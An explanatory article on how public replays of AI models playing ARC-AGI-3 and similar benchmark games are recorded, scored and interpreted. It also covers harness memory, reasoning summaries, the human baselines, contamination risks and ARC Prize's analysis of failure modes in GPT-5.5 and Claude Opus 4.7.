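# Public replays of AI models playing benchmark games, and what they show about the models' reasoning

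## What a game replay records, and what it leaves out

A game replay is a stored game that a reader can step through move by move. Organisations that test AI models on games publish such replays, often with some of the model's own text beside each move. The players are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so they produce text as they play. A score shows only that a model lost, and researchers hope to learn why from the replay.

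A replay usually shows the screens, the moves and part of the run's transcript in a form people can follow. The full transcript contains all the text that passed between the model and the software around it, including every input, every reply, and every call to an outside tool with its result. Much of the difficulty in interpreting replays comes from not knowing what the omitted text contained.

### Screens, moves and the rule that connects them

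ARC-AGI-3 is a 2026 benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The games have a very simple format, which their maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and replies with one action: a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The game then computes the next frame. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so a model that spends ten minutes on a move faces the same position as one that answers at once.

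Write $s_t$ for the state of the game after $t$ moves and $a_t$ for the next move. A game is deterministic if a fixed rule $f$ always gives the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Anyone who has the starting state, the rule and the list of moves can then compute every later state exactly. Rerunning the moves also recovers any parts of the state that the screen does not show, such as a counter running in the background. A short list of key presses can therefore replace thousands of stored pictures.

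Chance complicates this only a little. StarCraft II, a war game that AI researchers have used for years, is mostly deterministic, according to *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced it as a research environment. The main random elements are weapon speed and the engine's update order. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a StarCraft II replay file holds all the players' actions plus a random seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" values. Reconstructing the game also requires the same rule $f$ that was used in the original match. To extract data from human matches, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, load each StarCraft II replay in the matching version of the game.

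The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic. Before accepting a game, the foundation plays back recordings of known wins and losses to confirm that the engine reproduces them, and *ARC-AGI-3* lists auditing and later analysis of models among the reasons for this check. The same model may still move differently from the same position the next time, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The list of moves determines everything that happened on the board but contains nothing about how the model chose them.

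For most of the history of game records, nobody expected them to show a player's reasoning. The earliest surviving records of Go games are in a Chinese collection from around 1100. Chess players have also long written down their moves, and since 1993 they have had a standard text format that both people and programs can read. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs simulation contests in which entrants submit software agents that play one another. Its code saves each game as structured data or shows it in a web player. *Orbit Wars episodes (strong-player replays)*, a dataset from one 2026 contest, gathers more than 35,000 of these games so that new agents can train by imitating good ones. DeepMind also released replays for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, which ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement,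 came with replays of all the games the system had played there. Those replays contain only moves, because AlphaStar did not produce text.

People still infer what a model is thinking from its replays. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the AlphaStar project, said that AlphaStar "knows exactly when to engage or disengage". That may be a fair description of how it played, but he was inferring what it knew from its moves alone. Such claims become much easier to make when a model's own commentary accompanies the moves.

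### The harness decides what the model sees

A language model plays a game through a harness, software that presents the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it retains between turns. Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a series of public contests between models, in August 2025. At the launch, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described harnesses as the frameworks that connect each model to the game and enforce the rules. The harness's control over memory matters most for reading replays, because a model carries nothing from one request to the next by itself. On each turn it has only what the harness sends or asks the model's provider to restore.

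An invented game shows how much a replay can leave out. The first screen has a yellow piece, a purple tile beside it and a red bar across a corridor. On turn one, the model writes "Trying right" and presses the right arrow. The piece lands on the purple tile, the tile vanishes and the bar turns green. On turn two, the model compares the two screens in its private reasoning. It concludes that touching the tile changed the bar, guesses that a green bar lets the piece through, and plans to walk through it. Its reply contains only "Moving down" and the move. The third screen shows the piece next to the green bar.

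| What the harness keeps | What the model has on turn three | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including private reasoning | Three screens, both moves, both replies, the theory about the bar and the plan | It can carry out the plan |
| Screens, moves and replies | Three screens, both moves, "Trying right" and "Moving down" | It has to work out the theory again from the screens |
| The same, minus the oldest turn | The last two screens, the second move and "Moving down" | It has no sign that a tile existed or that the bar was ever red |

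Suppose the model now turns back from the bar. If the harness has dropped the oldest turn, the model cannot work out the rule from what remains. The replay shows the same three screens whichever harness was in use, so a viewer is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the model failed to learn a rule it had just seen at work. The model would still have had the rule if it had written on turn two that the purple tile turned the bar green, because that note would have been kept under all of these settings.

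Real harnesses differ in these ways. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. ARC Prize had reasons for keeping the setup minimal. It tells every model, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," and choosing what to write down is part of the test. The model in the invented game wasted its chance to carry information forward, but a viewer can't tell from the screens whether to count this as poor reasoning or as an unfamiliar way of working.

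### Four kinds of text beside a move

The words next to a move in a replay can come from four quite different places.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working out its next move. Because the trace comes before the move and can influence it, it is the most valuable text to have. It can also be very long. OpenAI says its models usually produce between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (word fragments) per response.

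Providers often supply a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, a second model writes the summary, and the model doing the reasoning never receives it. Google Cloud's *Thinking* includes a sample summary for a school algebra problem with the sentence "My gut tells me to try factoring". A reader could easily mistake that line in a replay for the model's reasoning as it happened, but Google Cloud defines such text as an abbreviated version of that reasoning.

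Visible notes are whatever the model writes in its reply alongside the move. They can be terse. During one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this note records the turn count, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it is facing. A model writes notes like these because later turns may depend on them, and it can leave out any doubts or rejected plans that influenced the move.

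An analyst can also ask the model to explain a move. If the request comes after the game, the answer cannot have influenced the move, and if the harness discarded the reasoning, the model must reconstruct its reasons from the same record the analyst has. Asking for a reason with every move avoids the delay but changes the conditions of play, because the model must justify each move and may see its earlier justifications on later turns.

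Published files do not always make clear which kind of text they hold. The recording format in ARC Prize's *Recordings & Replays* attaches a "reasoning" field to each action. In the sample file, the field is empty for one action and holds the thought "move up" for the next. An empty field means only that nobody stored any text, so the model may still have reasoned.

### What outside readers could get in late 2026

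The three largest American providers all withhold the full reasoning traces of their hosted models. OpenAI returns only a summary, and only to developers who ask for one. It can preserve reasoning between turns for the model to reuse, but developers cannot read the preserved text. Anthropic states that "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought," and its recent models omit the summary unless the developer requests it. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes an encrypted record of each stretch of reasoning, with an optional summary.

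Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Replays from before and after that change therefore provide different kinds of evidence, even when both label the text "thinking".

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. Developers who run OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the harness should drop earlier reasoning from later turns once the model has given a finished reply, but keep it if the model's last message was a tool call. Whether a gpt-oss player can see its old plans may therefore depend on whether the programmer set up a move as a reply or as a tool call, and viewers wouldn't notice the difference on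 the screen.

Visible notes are part of the ordinary reply, so they are available for every provider if whoever ran the game publishes them. Requested explanations are less dependable. Anthropic warns that on several recent Claude models, the system may refuse a request meant to elicit the model's internal reasoning in the reply. The difference between asking why a model made a move and asking for its internal reasoning isn't obvious, so an analyst who requests explanations for hundreds of moves could have some refused.

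The organisation that runs a benchmark sees no more of a model's reasoning than the public does. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved between turns, it described that reasoning as something "which we don't see".

### What the model did, wrote and understood

Claims about what the model did are the easiest to support, because the replay records its moves. If the game is deterministic, anyone with the right version of the engine can rerun those moves and check that they produce the states shown in the replay.

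To know what the model wrote, a reader needs the transcript, or at least an assurance about where the text came from and what the publisher cut. A summary isn't enough, because another model or process produced its wording. Authentic text can reveal things that the moves can't. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the foundation found the line "Target is Green (3)" in the model's reasoning. The prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or its colour numbering, yet the model used the correct number. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had met ARC data in training. The inference is a good one because it depends on the model having produced a particular fact, not on the model being right about its own thinking.

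It is much harder to determine what the model understood. Winning doesn't show that it understood the game. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of the public ARC-AGI-3 games by playing back human moves, and a player pressing keys at random clears the first level of one of them, ls20, once in 355 attempts. Stating the right rule doesn't show understanding either, since the model may then move for some other reason. Experiments on faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reports what determined a move, test for this directly.

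Understanding in these games means having a world model, which is an account of the objects, rules and goal that is good enough to predict what a move will do. Saying that a model understands a game is therefore partly a claim about moves it never made. If the model in the invented game has learned the rule about the purple tile, it should look for the tile on a later level where the bar is in a different place, and it should predict that touching the tile will have an effect. One replay covers a single path through the game and may never reach a position that tests this. Several levels that reuse a rule help, as do written predictions that can be checked against the next screen.

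An apparent lack of understanding needs the same care, and rerunning the game can reveal more than rereading the replay. OpenAI looked at replays in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol seemed, in the company's words, not "too bright". It then changed what the harness preserved between turns, and the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

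## How ARC-AGI-3 games are recorded, scored and published

ARC-AGI-3 has its own scoring scale. The 13.3% and 38.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how many moves the model made, how many moves people needed on the same levels, and which of the benchmark's games the model played. Official scores come from different games than the ones anyone can watch.

### The games

ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 with 135 games, all handmade in its own small studio. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest explains only how to submit a move and what carries over to the next turn. The model has to work out from the screen what the objects are, what each key does and what counts as winning.

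ARC Prize's *Actions* lists seven actions besides a reset. Four usually work as directions, a fifth varies by game (it might rotate a piece, for example), and the other two are click and undo. Each game uses only some of these. After every move, the player receives a list of the actions now available, but when clicking is available, the list doesn't identify which cells will respond.

The designers limited the games to ideas that people grasp without schooling: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They kept out letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", so training on text should help a model little. To check that games were novel, they treated two as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

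Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The first is an easy tutorial, so random key presses can sometimes clear it, as in ls20. For the other levels, the studio ran programs that pressed keys at random up to a million times to make sure that luck alone would not win them. Early success can therefore mislead viewers, because a model can clear the first level by accident and reach the third without having learned the rule it needs there.

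### Re-running a stored game

The studio first tried Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote its own in Python. Rerunning stored moves on this engine makes audits possible, and it also helped the designers find bugs and check that changes hadn't broken older games. A rerun also gives an auditor the number of moves on each level, which is most of what's needed to recompute the score.

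Each line of a recording holds the time, the action, the number of levels completed so far, the actions now available and usually the frame. Developers can leave out the frames to make the file smaller, as ARC Prize explains in its guide to the format.

Rerunning a recording requires the version of the game it was recorded on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on 14 April 2026. If a new version moves a wall, the old key presses may send the piece somewhere else, and the recording would look faulty. To prevent this, recordings include a version code in the game's identifier, as in "ls20-016295f7601e".

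### The replay page

ARC Prize's results pages link to replays of individual games in a viewer called *ARC-AGI-3 Replay*. A replay page shows the current level and a summary panel with the score, the model, the harness and its configuration, the game and a session number. The harness is worth checking first. Keyboard shortcuts move the replay forwards or backwards by frame, step or marker. A single action can set off a short animation, so one move may span several frames.

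Writers can also cite frame numbers like page numbers. ARC Prize cited frames 219 and 235 when it described the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote during a game called s5i5, so readers can compare each note with the board at those frames.

The viewer shows a coloured picture, but OpenAI points out that the games return only a text version of each frame and the current level. Two matching shapes that a person spots at a glance reached the model as part of a grid of 4,096 values. ARC Prize argues that this format is not what holds models back. It cites a variant of the game tr87 on which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, with frames in the same format. This argument is weaker than it looks because the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its history, which may have helped it read the grids as well as remember them.

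The reasoning log appears beside the board. Its contents depend on the software that played the game, which can attach up to 16 kilobytes of "reasoning" (roughly 16,000 characters of English) to each action but doesn't have to. ARC Prize describes this reasoning as being "for audit or research purposes". The longest reasoning traces would not fit within the limit, even if a provider released them.

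Some replay pages show only the line "No reasoning log captured." ARC Prize's viewer also displays this line while it loads the session's data, so the log may not be empty if the page is still loading. Logged text may not be a model's reasoning, either. ARC Prize's sample code for a player that moves at random fills the field with a sentence of the form "Chose … randomly", which the programmer wrote in advance. Another sample picks a random action when it finds no valid one in a language model's reply. In a replay of a home-made agent built on that sample, a baffling move may have been picked at random by the code rather than chosen by the model.

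The log may also contain less information than the tester has. ARC Prize's own benchmarking software saves the model's replies and token counts in files on the computer that runs it, alongside the recording.

### From moves to a score

The score is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level $l$ that the model completes, let $h_l$ be the human baseline, the number of actions a typical successful person needed, and let $a_l$ be the number the model used. The level score is

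$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores $(10/20)^2 = 25\%$. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thought 50% was too generous for such inefficient play. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

The per-level cap of 1.15 comes from ARC Prize's current methodology page. The formula in the launch report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 1.32, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.

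Each level's score then counts in proportion to its level number. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15, so a 25% score on the first level adds $0.25 \times 1/15$, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the game score. An invented game shows how the parts combine.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Added to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
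| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 25 | 115% (capped) | 23.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0% |

The game score is 44.7%. A second cap limits each game's score to the completed levels' share of the total weight. Here that cap is 10/15, or 66.7%, no matter how well the model plays the first four levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

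ARC Prize's examples also use five levels, but the real games have more. The first level has a weight of 1/21 in a six-level game and 1/55 in lf52, a public game with ten levels.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score. Exploratory moves count as much as purposeful ones. Very different games can therefore end with similar scores, and a model that finishes a game can score lower than one that doesn't. In a five-level game, a model that completes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human baseline on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 40%. Readers need the replay to see how a model reached its score.

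To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore $(1/5)^2$, or 4%. Some replays end at this limit, so a viewer can't tell whether the model would have solved the level with more moves.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, but on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put it out of reach however well the player did afterwards. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median among people who completed the level, using the slower of the two middle results when the number of people is even. It also raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15, so that one poor level would no longer pull down an otherwise excellent game. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores, which is small now but about as much as the best model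 at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored in total (0.50%).

### Games to watch and games that count

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Outsiders can read replays only from the 25 public ones. The official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize uses to test models that run on their providers' computers. ARC Prize keeps the other 55 fully private for its prize competition.

ARC Prize publishes official scores alongside public games. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 25 public games below that model's official score of 30.16%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 replays, ARC Prize puts links to public games beside scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, and explains in a footnote that the scores come from the semi-private set. It writes that "we can see the thought process behind the score", but readers see the model's reasoning in games that didn't count toward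 that score.

How much this matters depends on how similar the public and withheld games are, and ARC Prize deliberately made them different. The withheld games cover a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones. The launch report also describes the public games as materially easier for both people and models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness, which fits that description. But in its testing policy, as of November 2026, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and expects models to score lower on them. The policy doesn't explain the reversal. Stronger models may find different things difficult, but that is a guess. If a failure recurs across the public replays, it is reasonable to hypothesize that it also occurs in the withheld games, but nobody outside ARC Prize can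 check.

ARC Prize also tests each configuration only once and does not average over repeated runs, so a single replay might show an unusual game.

The ARC Prize Foundation does not report public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because developers can prepare for games they have already seen. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. Opus 4.6 played tr87 far better with the Duke harness, but scored 0.0% on bp35 with or without it.

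Viewers also can't always see from a replay how an agent prepared. The software company Agno runs its own contest on the public games, and Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* offers a "warm" mode in which an agent starts with what it learned in previous runs. Agno then plays the finished games through ARC Prize's server to obtain an official scorecard. An agent in this mode might go straight to the goal because it explored the game in an earlier run, and a viewer could mistake that for quick understanding.

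### The human games

The human baselines come from testing sessions in San Francisco. Members of the public played candidate games for 90 minutes and usually earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they got the same short prompt as the models and the same information about available actions, and nobody told them that the games were a test for AI. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30. They could restart the level they were on but couldn't go back to earlier ones.

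The designers watched step-by-step replays of these sessions to find where people got stuck, much as analysts now study models. They often concluded that the game was unclear and revised it. A game qualified only if at least two people solved it completely. The games have therefore been revised to fix problems that human players had, but they are not revised when a model gets stuck.

In April 2026, ARC Prize published 342 human playthroughs, covering every attempt at the 25 public games in its summary table. Researchers can use them to check the public baselines, see how widely people's action counts varied, and compare a model's route through a level with people's routes. They can also tell whether a game is hard throughout or mainly at the start. In cd82, two of the 11 players never got past the second level, but eight of the other nine solved the whole game.

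ARC Prize's description of the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans" means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did. In the records, all ten players solved r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. The table adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or about 42%.

OpenAI estimated from the published logs that a typical person would score 48%. The figure is below 100%, even though the scale takes human performance as its standard, because the baseline for a level includes only people who completed it, while a tester who didn't complete it scores zero for it. OpenAI published the estimate in a post arguing that the official test understated its model's ability, so it had some reason to prefer a low human figure. But anyone can redo the calculation from the open data, and 48% seems plausible given that fewer than half of the attempts ended in a full solution. However, ARC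 Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, which probably raised the human average.

The estimate comes from the public games, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on those games (13.3% or 38.3%), not its official score of 7.8%.

### What publication costs

The published human games include at least two full solutions to every public game. A developer that collects text and data from the web may train a model on them, perhaps unintentionally. If that model then goes straight to the right object in a replay, the move could come from memory rather than discovery, and the board would look the same either way.

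Models can also benefit without seeing a solution. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer might ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of what the hidden test could contain. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether by accident or by design. Part of its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code without having been told it.

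ARC Prize therefore made much less of ARC-AGI-3 public. The previous benchmark had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize also identifies the games by codes such as ls20 and keeps their descriptive names private, because a name might give away the goal.

The debate over Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether such measures worked. The model scored nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained the model on similar puzzles, since it developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement there over the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus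 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on this genre of game.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by far less. The evidence fits either explanation or a mixture of the two. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on the semi-private games, so the scores can no longer help separate the best models' general ability from practice on the genre.

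The withheld games could also leak. To test a hosted model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the provider's computers, which is why it calls them semi-private rather than private. It requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps none of the test data. It also plans to release a new benchmark roughly every year, and it treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of a leak. That gap is hard to interpret while ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder, and it can't help detect a leak once a model scores close to 100% on both.

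Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a requirement that some data be kept. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model because the requirement would have applied to its private test set. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The dispute seems only partly resolved for that model. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, gives Fable 5 scores of 98.5% and 89.2% on the two earlier ARC benchmarks but leaves its ARC-AGI-3 entry blank. ARC Prize must have had some figures by late July, when The Decoder cited it as putting "Fable-class" models at around 20%. A successor, Claude Fable 5.2, has an ARC-AGI-3 score of 97.72% from November, so by then the two organisations had agreed on terms for sending the games. The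 results page doesn't give those terms or the reason Fable 5's entry is still blank.

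## The reading of 160 games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

On 1 May 2026, five weeks after the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize published a study of 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the withheld games. ARC Prize identified three recurring types of failure in the public games and concluded that the two models tended to make different mistakes.

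The study is strongest on individual games, especially ka59, where Opus won a level while acting on a false theory. Its comparison of the two models is weaker because the text ARC Prize read for GPT-5.5 didn't come from the runs that produced the model's score.

### How ARC Prize read the games

The team first downloaded the moves, logs and reasoning text for every public game the two models had played. One run per model on each of the 25 public games would make only 50 replays, so the 160 must include repeats or several settings. ARC Prize doesn't give the breakdown.

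Next, the team wrote a correct strategy for each game as an answer key. It gave the key and the model's text to coding agents, which are AI programs that can open files and run code, and asked them to find where the reasoning went wrong. The agents were OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so each company's software helped analyze its own model's games. The team compared the findings across each model's games, and then between the models. Finally, a person checked the findings by hand because the agents can make mistakes.

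An answer key keeps readers from believing a fluent but false theory, but it also gives them hindsight. If a model lists five guesses about a game and the third happens to be right, a reader with the key will notice it and may report that the model found the answer and abandoned it. But when the model made that guess, no evidence yet favoured it over the other four.

ARC Prize also looked only for failures. If players who win a game compare it to Tetris too, that comparison isn't what makes the others lose. ARC Prize had few wins by these models to check against, and its recordings of human players contain moves but no commentary.

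### Knowing the controls but not the goal

ARC Prize calls its first failure mode "true local effect, false world model" and describes it as the most dominant pattern. The model identifies what a key does but doesn't work out how that effect fits into the game as a whole.

The main example is cd82, a painting game. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes the task as reproducing a target pattern by moving paint droppers over a canvas and choosing colours. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the paint container, and by step 6 it had observed another key dip or pour the paint. It never combined these into the plan in ARC Prize's answer key, to turn the container the right way and then dip it to recreate the pattern in the top left corner, and it scored 0% on the game.

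Opus scored 0% in cn04 too, although it correctly found at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. It tried to make whole shapes overlap, which wasn't the aim, and by step 60 it was following signs of progress in the top row that had nothing to do with winning.

In both games, Opus understood the controls fairly well but was wrong about the goal. This is a narrower problem than misunderstanding the whole game, since a model can predict the result of every move without knowing the goal. Lehmann and colleagues built a system called Tycho that lets a model write a program to simulate the game and test it against the moves so far. In one run of the game sk48, the later Opus 4.8 had a simulator that repeatedly reproduced every observed move exactly, but nothing on the screen had revealed the goal. The model guessed at several, including a horizontal train of colours and a vertical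 dock, and carried out long plans to reach them. After 314 actions it hadn't completed a level. The same model completed all eight levels in another run, in which the program was repaired automatically whenever it made a wrong prediction.

Tycho also suggests what Opus 4.7 was missing in cd82. Before its first move on the fifth level, Opus 4.8 had a program that matched all 38 earlier moves it was checked against. The program found a sequence of 13 actions that would produce the target pattern, and the model carried them out and cleared the level on its first attempt. A viewer who saw only those 13 actions would have good reason to think the player knew both the controls and the goal.

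### Mistaking the game for Breakout

The second failure mode is treating an unfamiliar game as a familiar one. ARC Prize found that the models described the games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Boulder Dash and many others, then wasted moves on features of those games that the benchmark games lack. For example, GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding areas with colour.

In the best-known example, GPT-5.5 took the game ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model as writing that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top", and reports that it thought the central object might be the ball. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, by jyesawtellrickson, explains that in the 2025 preview version of ls20 the player has to match the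 colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy.

The Decoder writes that this assumption killed any chance of progress, but the quotation can't show that, because "could be" and "might be" express only a possibility. Showing that the idea determined the model's moves would require moves that make sense only in Breakout, such as sliding an object along the bottom of the screen to meet a ball, repeated after they had no effect. ARC Prize does claim that such analogies "hijacked action selection", but it gives no step numbers for ls20, though it does for cd82 and cn04.

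Other models made similar comparisons. *Tezzel's hypnotic tile grids* (Stone, 2026) describes a game about translating symbols that xAI's Grok called a clone of Arkanoid and Google's Gemini called rock paper scissors. Arkanoid is a descendant of Breakout, and both may be common guesses for a coloured grid with something near the top.

Comparing a new game to an old one can be useful, and ARC Prize accepts that recalling general ideas can help. Its list of misleading comparisons includes Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. But in ka59 the player pushes pieces into outlines of the same shape, so thinking of Sokoban would have been a good start. A comparison becomes a problem when a model keeps it after what happens on the board shows it is wrong, and a viewer can see this only by following the model's later moves.

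### How Opus won a level of ka59 on a false theory

The first level of ka59 has two pieces and two target outlines, and Opus 4.7 understood that much. It cleared the level in 37 actions, and its play would have looked competent to anyone watching only the board.

Opus mistakenly wrote that clicking teleported the active piece. ARC Prize describes the second piece as "switchable", and Lehmann and colleagues refer to "selection clicks" in the same game, so a click apparently chooses which piece the player controls. A model could confuse the two because, when it clicks on the second piece and presses an arrow, something moves at the spot it clicked. A player who assumes that there is only one active piece will conclude that the piece jumped there.

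The two theories make the same prediction in some situations and different ones in others:

| What the player does | If a click teleports the active piece | If a click chooses which piece to control |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the second piece, then presses an arrow | A piece moves from the clicked spot | A piece moves from the clicked spot |
| Looks at where the first piece was | The space is empty | The first piece is still there |
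| Clicks an empty target | The piece appears in the target | The target stays empty |

A player can finish an easy level by clicking and then moving, whether or not clicking teleports the piece. ARC Prize calls the win a coincidence, because Opus misread the control but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The screen probably already showed evidence against teleporting, since the first piece should have stayed where it was, but Opus could win without noticing it.

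Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push pieces into place. Opus carried over its theory that clicking moved a piece and extended it to "click each target to fill it". It kept clicking even though the targets didn't fill, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game, which is in the range possible from the first level alone (at most 4.8% in a game with six levels).

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports a similar case with a different system. An early version of the agent cleared the first level of wa30 with a theory about "pushable boxes", then failed the second because it relied on the same theory. So the pattern in ka59 also occurs in another game and outside ARC Prize's test software.

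### The next level as a test of understanding

A model's notes alone are a poor guide to how it will play. Opus won the level on ka59 while its notes contained the false theory. On ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but couldn't use it to make progress.

Failure on the next level is stronger evidence for two reasons. The game engine determines whether a player has cleared a level, so nobody has to interpret a sentence. A new level can also put the player in a position where the right and wrong theories lead to different moves.

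The weight of a result $E$ can be written as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{right rule})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong rule})}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the result barely helps tell the two apart. In an invented example, players with the right rule clear level 1 90% of the time and players with the wrong one clear it 60% of the time. A win then has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which is weak evidence that the player had the right rule. If the figures for level 2 are 80% and 5%, a failure there has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts the odds that the player had the right rule to roughly a fifth of what they were.

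Winning a later level is also informative, because random play should almost never do it. *ARC-AGI-3* sets the limit at one random win in 10,000 tries. Even so, the model may have a wrong theory that happens to work for two levels.

A model's failure on the next level doesn't identify what it is missing, because the new level may have introduced a rule that it couldn't have learned from the old one. In m0r0, another of the public games, the direction that brings two markers together on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. Wu and colleagues ran three games with Opus 5, a later and much stronger model, in a setup that let it write programs and consult a complete log of its moves. In all three, Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where that direction was wrong. It hadn't misunderstood level 4, because the direction had been correct there.

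Two of the runs then rewrote their programs to make the direction a setting to check on each level. On level 6, they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The third run replaced the old direction with the new one, and was wrong again on level 6 before correcting itself. It still cleared all 183 levels of the public games and scored 99.95%. Carrying a false belief into a level does little harm if the player drops it when the board shows it is wrong, which Opus 4.7 didn't do in ka59.

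In a later run of ka59, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing in Tycho, caught this kind of mistake before wasting any moves on it. On the sixth level, it had assumed from earlier levels that all the pistons extended downwards. Its program searched all 6,888 positions reachable under that assumption and found no way to win. The model then guessed that a piston extends away from whatever surface it is fixed to. The first move of its new plan made orange edges appear on the pistons where the new rule predicted. The twelfth move carried a piece upwards through a barrier, which confirmed the rest. The model finished the level in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132.

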